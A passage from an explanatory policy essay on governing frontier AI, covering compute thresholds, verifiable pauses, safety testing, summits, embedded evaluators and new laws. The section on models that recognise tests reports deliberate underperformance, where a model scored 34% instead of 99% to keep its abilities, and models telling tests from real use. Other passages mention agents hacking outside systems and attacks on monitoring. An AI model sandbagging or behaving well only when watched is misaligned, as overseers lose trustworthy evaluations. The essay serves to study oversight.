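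Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take less than 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. At that rate, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would keep it covering the same ability for about two more years. Legislators who rely on compute would have to keep lowering the number, and each reduction would bring smaller developers under the rules.

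Kaplan's figures on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, also show how reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without a larger initial training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The scores came from different test settings, and the two companies measure loss on different data, so only large gaps mean much. Still, a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, the more capable model.

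Compute still matters despite the disclosure. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates for the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money paid for answering customers, but research also takes a lot of compute, because staff and AI agents have to test each new idea by training a model. A threshold for a single training run does not count any of these experiments.

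Some researchers would therefore count a company's total research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI agents. In this model, if a government halved research compute and labour stayed the same, progress would slow by about 27%. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts that share below half after accounting for the growth in research compute, and sees this as a reason to restrict such compute.

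Such a limit requires a definition of research, and companies would have a strong incentive to label their research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little, while leaving room for safety work and for serving customers. Outsiders would also need to see how a company divides its chips among these purposes. Anthropic has begun to publish that division, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor it. This kind of limit would lose one advantage of the original threshold, which a developer could check with a simple calculation.

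### Hardware that could verify a pause

The most ambitious proposals use compute to stop a training run rather than to trigger paperwork. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". One of the authors is Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI. The system would rest on three kinds of control:

- Chipmakers would build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working when it reached a set number of operations or when its licence expired.
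- Authorities would keep a register of chips and follow each one from the factory to its user, and sellers would have to check who their customers were.
- Governments would restrict exports and set quotas for how many chips anyone could produce.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to income tax. A legislature defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it in advance, and auditors look for cheats afterwards. Here, an agreement would set the limit on training, the hardware would block most violations, and inspectors would search for the rest. They admit that some mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to chips. They also do not assume that governments want such a system.

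They prefer compute to safety tests as the trigger because tests can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. They would use tests to adjust the limit. An expert panel could lower it whenever a new model reached a known level of ability with less compute than its predecessors. This resembles the clause that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047, except that the regulator would do the measuring instead of the developer.

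Casper and colleagues' defence of thresholds does not extend to using them to pause AI development. A threshold used this way is a substantive rule, and a badly placed one would forbid harmless research or permit a dangerous training run. The case for it has to rest on the size of the possible catastrophe.

A pause would also need safeguards against cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals by three tasks for inspectors: making sure that known data centres obey the rules, that newly made chips go only to those data centres, and that nobody keeps chips at a hidden site. Most of the proposals concentrate on the first task. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible, because in the worst case somebody can switch off the power. They think inspectors could also track new chips, as long as so few factories can make them.

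Finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as the limit falls. Satellites can usually identify a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with a tenth as many chips looks much like an ordinary commercial building. This estimate comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Records help, but Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine the legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check on each other.

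How much inspectors can miss therefore depends on how high the limit is. At the H100 speed given earlier, 1,000 chips would take about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and the model would be obsolete by then. A run of 10^25 would take them less than ten months. Among the proposals that specify a strict limit, it ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so some would require inspectors to find sites that satellites cannot reliably distinguish from other buildings.

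Anthropic's figures made this problem look more urgent. The day after their release, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, called them "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that training the first Fable model took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then would reduce that to about 10^26. With those methods, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would still need more than nine months to train it.

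## How did testing models become the remedy that governments and companies both accepted?

A regulator can only guess at a model's abilities from its training compute, whereas an evaluation tests them directly. Governments and the leading companies both took up testing in 2023, partly because it committed them to little. A company can let others test its model without promising to withhold it if the results are bad, and a minister can open a testing institute without yet deciding what would be too dangerous to sell.

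### From a named danger to a decision

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, described how testing might prevent a catastrophe. Their paper, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A regime of the kind they had in mind has five steps:

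1. Name a dangerous ability. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, including breaking into computers, helping people acquire weapons, deceiving people, and spreading copies of itself to other machines.
2. Build a test for it. The real thing is usually illegal, so testers use a stand-in. They might ask the model to break into a practice network, or check whether volunteers write better plans for a weapon with its help.
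3. Set the result that triggers action. Developers should do this before the test, because afterwards they will have an expensive finished model and every reason to find the result acceptable.
4. Decide who does the testing. The developer knows the model best but wants to sell it. Outsiders are less biased but need time, money and a version of the model without its safeguards.
5. Decide what follows from a bad result. The developer might stop training, delay the release, guard the model more closely against theft or warn the government.

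Shevlane and colleagues wanted two kinds of test, one for what a model is able to do and one for what it tends to do. The second is harder, because a test can show whether a model is able to break into a practice network, but nobody can stage every situation in which it might misbehave. They therefore suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a criminal used it or that the model itself had bad aims.

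A good score on a hacking test proves that the model can hack, but a bad score proves much less, since a cleverer tester might have got more out of the same model. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If the public holds 10 million conversations a day, it will happen about 1,000 times a day.

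### An if-then promise at work

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. These frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain ability, the company will add certain safeguards before going further.

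One of Anthropic's commitments was to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could substantially help somebody with a basic technical education make or obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had to act on this commitment in 2025. It gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%.

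When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. It added programs that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and it limited how fast data could leave its servers, which makes a file as large as a model harder to steal.

The commitment worked, in that a worrying result led the company to accept expense and inconvenience. But Anthropic had written the threshold, designed the test and interpreted the score, and its safeguards were already largely ready. A framework is harder to follow when the safeguards would take another year and a competitor is about to release a model. Companies have since given themselves more flexibility in that situation. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable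 protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

### Bletchley and the first institutes

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release by people inside and outside the company. Britain wanted to spread the idea internationally, and on 1 and 2 November it held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

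Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with the leading companies that states should help to test models before and after release. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that would do the testing.

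The agreement gave the institutes no right to demand access to a model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the British institute test their models before release. But in August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

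The British institute became good at testing models. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 and had found a way round the safeguards of every system it attacked. It also reported that its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This suggests that some developers were fixing what testers found. However, developers were free to ignore the findings, and the institute could not block the release of a model that did badly.

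### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit that would define the level at which a risk became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a weaker promise to work on shared thresholds. China attended the summit but did not sign.

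No government or institute had the job of checking whether the companies kept their word, so outsiders did some of the checking. The evaluation group METR compares the companies' published frameworks. By the end of 2025 about a dozen companies had published one, but several of the original signatories had not. Volunteers also checked a promise in PauseAI's campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The frameworks were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and wanted to talk about investment. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It mentions the companies' commitments without recording who had met them. Britain refused to sign because it found that the text was vague on global governance and said too little about national security. The United States refused too, and Vice President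 J.D. Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The shared thresholds governments had promised in Seoul did not appear.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The word "safety" had become a political liability in Washington, but officials still wanted to know whether models could help with hacking and biological weapons, and both bodies kept testing for this.

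The United States was willing to sign by the time of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, when it joined more than 80 countries in endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The declaration is easy to endorse. MeriTalk quotes its support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and for policies that "enable innovation", and it sets no threshold or deadline that anyone could check. The American delegation also announced its "rejection of global governance" at the summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Companies promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, which is useful but has little to do with catastrophe.

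Later in 2026 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed American principles that encourage governments to avoid creating new regulators and to evaluate new technology together with private companies. The summits had thus moved from a shared warning of catastrophe to something almost every government could sign. Testing stayed in the texts because governments could now support it without doing anything else.

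### The executive order of June 2026

Meanwhile, testing was becoming more serious in Washington, where the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April had alarmed officials. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had also renegotiated its older deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

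On 2 June, eight days before Amodei called for compulsory testing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials have the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models.

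The order asks for less than the 30-day review before public release that news reports usually describe. A developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days", with no minimum, before it shows the model to "other trusted partners". Models are designated as covered based only on tests of their ability to aid cyberattacks, so one that was exceptionally helpful to a bioterrorist could escape designation. The order also does not specify what happens if a model does alarmingly well on the tests. An earlier version reportedly asked for 90 days, and lobbying cut that to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but both the May draft and the final order forbid any compulsory licence or clearance, as Tech Policy Press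 points out.

The government soon showed that it could also use its powers over exports. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* gives the wording). The order in effect took both models off the market, and they returned only after Anthropic worked with officials on their security. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only.

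That description fits the pressure on the companies better than the procedure. A licensing authority publishes its requirements, and an applicant can meet them or sue, but here a developer cannot know in advance what would satisfy the government. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would show the finished framework only to participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can’t have secret, voluntary rules". Fortune (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were also secret. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked the president to publish the framework.

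Keeping the tests themselves secret is defensible, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass, and a hacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the rules about which companies take part, who gets early access and what officials do with a bad result.

### Models that recognise a test

Secrecy also doesn't address a problem that has grown as models have become more capable. Relying on a test result means assuming that the model was trying during the test and will behave the same way afterwards, and neither assumption is safe for recent models.

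In 2024 the evaluation company Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of arithmetic problems and some background documents. The model got 99% right when the documents included a reason to do well, but only 34% when they included a warning that a high score would lead developers to remove its mathematical ability, though nobody had told it to fail. The experiment was artificial, since the documents almost gave the model its motive, but a regime that holds back capable models creates much the same motive.

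In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. If shown one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues worried that a model might behave well only while being watched. Testers can respond by making their scenarios more realistic, or by examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. But examining internal activity requires access that developers do not usually give to outsiders. By 2026, the worry about models behaving well only under observation had become one of the better reasons for moving testers inside the company, where they can see how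 developers trained the model and how it behaved outside tests.

### Evaluators at the next desk

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, without waiting for the other companies.

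Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to develop it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which makes it an odd choice as a sceptical outside evaluator.

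In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). They have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require the removal of information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

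Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement with banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the comparison defeats the proposal. The law requires banks to accept supervisors, and a bank that defies them faces ruinous fines, whereas METR is there only because Anthropic invited it. Without legal force behind them, Karpf argues, evaluators will end up working for the industry in one way or another. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one, while an evaluator on equal pay would be living on money from people invested in the company. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts until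 the company collapsed in 2001.

Karpf is right about the missing penalties, but Enron is an odd example. American law already penalized fraud and required listed companies to have their accounts audited. Andersen, Enron's auditor, failed partly because Enron paid it tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it for consulting. So a legal mandate would not be enough by itself, and who pays the evaluators matters about as much as who can punish the company.

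Others doubt METR in particular. Hendrix (2026) reports in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

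Anthropic (2026) had anticipated part of this in its June framework for governments, where it warned of "evaluator shopping", or companies looking for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random in high-stakes cases, that companies pay into a common fund, and that evaluators wait before taking a job in the industry. Those rules would answer much of what Karpf says about pay and the revolving door. They would also have prevented Anthropic from choosing its own evaluators, Accenture and METR, as it did three months later, though without a law somebody had to choose.

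METR's one sanction is to publish what it finds. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a bad report, but customers and legislators would notice. Anthropic has also been a listed company since November, and American law punishes listed companies that mislead investors, so a false statement about what the evaluators found could be expensive. An evaluator still has less power than a bank supervisor, because it can embarrass a company that tells the truth about a dangerous model but cannot stop the release. Blocking a release requires legal power, which the bills in Congress would create.

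### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, six days before Anthropic's announcement about METR, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

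The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to share information with outsiders can still break a confidentiality rule, especially if nobody has written down what may be shared. OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether a real secret leaked. Whichever side is right, employees at other AI companies who have bad news for an evaluator now have a reason to consult a lawyer first. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which solves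 the problem as long as the company stands by that instruction. A law protecting employees who speak to an authorised evaluator would be more reliable.

### The White House Accord

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed a promise to let outsiders in. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

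1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, and makes sure that they do not hack into anything.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks it again.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Large companies already organise their financial controls in a similar way, and the layers are sensible, but the accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". Basu also notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the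 company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team may therefore find the problem and still change nothing, so the outside auditor and the board matter more than the first two layers.

For two months the promises had no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force met the six companies to agree a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment about the board is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline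 for external auditor*.

A financial auditor compares a company's books with accounting rules that somebody else wrote. These auditors will instead apply standards written by the company they are auditing, and they may start work a month before those standards exist. The six have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. That might help, or it might produce rules no stricter than the least careful of them will accept.

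Karpf's objection applies more strongly to the accord than to METR's arrangement, where evaluators at least have a publicly stated right to publish. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to a president who does not want new AI regulation. He could still make things difficult for the company, as Anthropic learned in June, but the accord does not indicate when he would. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the timetable has a date for hiring the auditors but none for finishing an audit.

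## What did the laws that passed take from each remedy?

The White House Accord consists of promises, but by the end of 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws imposing duties on frontier developers. All of these laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover, and all make developers disclose how they handle the risks. None requires a licence or pauses development. Disclosure makes up most of the American laws, though it was not one of the five original remedies.

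The table also includes two texts that have no legal force, President Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047, because later legislators borrowed from them.

| Text and status | Research money | Prior approval | Compute threshold | Tests or audits | Disclosure | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023; revoked January 2025) | For AI in general (s. 5.2) | No | Yes (s. 4.2(b)) | No duty to test, only to report results (s. 4.2(a)) | To the government (s. 4.2(a)) | No |
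| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (duties since August 2025) | No | No | Yes (Art. 51) | Tests (Art. 55) | Mostly to regulators and business customers (Arts. 53, 55) | Yes, for the Commission (Art. 93) |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Plan for a public computing cluster | No | Yes (s. 22602(e)) | Both (s. 22603(b), (e)) | To the public and the attorney general (s. 22603(a), (f), (g)) | Yes, through the courts (s. 22606(a)) |
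| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The same plan, if the state budget pays for it (Gov. Code s. 11546.8) | No | Yes (s. 22757.11(i)) | Neither | To the public and a state agency (ss. 22757.12–13) | No |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025; in force from January 2027) | No | No | Yes | Neither | To the public and the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026; in force from January 2027) | No | No | Yes | Yearly audit from 2028 | To the public and the state | No |

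The laws took least from alignment research. Biden's order directed the National Science Foundation to set up at least four new AI research institutes and a pilot programme of shared computing, but mainly to advance American research. California's planned computing cluster would support safety research among other things, but the state has to find the money first.

### The European rules

The European rules took more from the original remedies than any American law did. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the European Commission still has serious concerns, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93. This power can stop one model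 on the market, which is far less than a pause.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The code's safety chapter covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to send the Commission a report on each new model by the time of release and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

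The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date for most of these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, but they did not change the timetable for frontier models. The delay was therefore worst for people worried about the harm AI already does, who had complained in 2023 that talk of catastrophe would push their concerns aside.

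### What SB 1047 would have required

California's first attempt was closer to the European rules, and in some ways stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to have protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it.

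Before using the finished model for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a comparably grave harm. If the risk was unreasonable, section 22603(c) would have forbidden releasing the model or using it inside the company. The developer would have made this judgement itself, without an official's advance approval, and answered in court if it was wrong, so this was not licensing.

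The bill had already lost some of its force in the legislature. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a proposed enforcement agency and to limit the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley still opposed it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

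Newsom (2024) made two main objections in the veto message of 29 September. One was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could "give the public a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The other was that it ignored how people would use a model, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Together, the objections suggest that the bill covered too few models but too many uses. Newsom still agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by Wiener's office.

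### The expert report

Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of how the state should regulate frontier AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It proposed to "trust but verify": because developers know their models best, the state should make them publish what they know and let independent people check it.

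The case for disclosure rested partly on how little companies were disclosing. A 2024 index gave 14 major developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15% for openness about their models' effects on the world. Bommasani and colleagues also cited tobacco and oil companies, which knew more from their own research about the harm their products did than they told the public. They thought AI companies could publish much more with little extra work, since they already produce most of the information for their own use. American courts are also more likely to uphold a law that requires companies to disclose plain facts than one that requires them to express opinions.

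Bommasani and colleagues called disclosure a means rather than an end, and considered outside assessment essential because developers cannot find every flaw in their own models. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, who risk a ban under some companies' terms of service if they test models without permission. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and setting up an incident-reporting system like those for aircraft and vaccines.

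### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's second bill followed much of this advice, and its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training, with detailed contents (s. 22603(a)(3)) | Required and published, but the developer chooses the standards (s. 22757.12(a)) |
| Means of full shutdown | Required (s. 22603(a)(2)) | Dropped |
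| Ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes (s. 22603(c)) | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 (s. 22603(e)) | Dropped |
| Account of each new model | Signed statement to the attorney general (s. 22603(f)) | Public report (s. 22757.12(c)) |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours (s. 22603(g)) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (s. 22757.13(c)) |
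| Checks by computing providers on customers who could train a large model | Yes (s. 22604) | Dropped |
| Who updates the definitions | A state agency, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models (Gov. Code s. 11547.6) | The legislature, on a state agency's advice (s. 22757.14) |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence (s. 22606) | $1 million per violation (s. 22757.15) |
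| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers (s. 22607) | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents (Labor Code s. 1107) |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model whose training compute cost $200 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

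Wiener weakened SB 53 in the last weeks before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts he made "to address opposition concerns". He dropped a requirement for yearly audits from 2030, a date meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. He raised the revenue at which a company faces the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

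The committee did not record which opponent had asked for which cut. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations said they would oppose it unless it changed further. In a joint letter, they asked unsuccessfully for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, fewer reports on internal use, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also thought a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error.

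The trade associations also complained that the revenue test would exempt small developers of dangerous models. The governor's own experts had likewise warned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's first objection when he vetoed SB 1047 had been much the same. Yet SB 53 kept that bill's compute threshold and put its main duties on even fewer companies. The legislature only noted, in section 1(n), that smaller developers might need regulating later. So Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 does not explain why he accepted SB 53. The new bill placed a much lighter burden on developers and had an expert report behind it.

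Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. It also worried that, without a law, competition would tempt companies to drop these practices. The state senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the law exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

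### What a disclosure law can enforce

SB 53 makes companies publish documents, and section 22757.15 also lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. The if-then commitments that companies had made voluntarily since 2023 therefore became enforceable in court.

But the developer still decides what to promise. The law requires it to explain its approach to outside testing, but doesn't require any testing by outsiders. The developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that no longer wants to promise to stop training, as Anthropic decided in February 2026, can legally drop the promise. Vague promises are also safer for the developer than precise ones. That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex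 model without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court.

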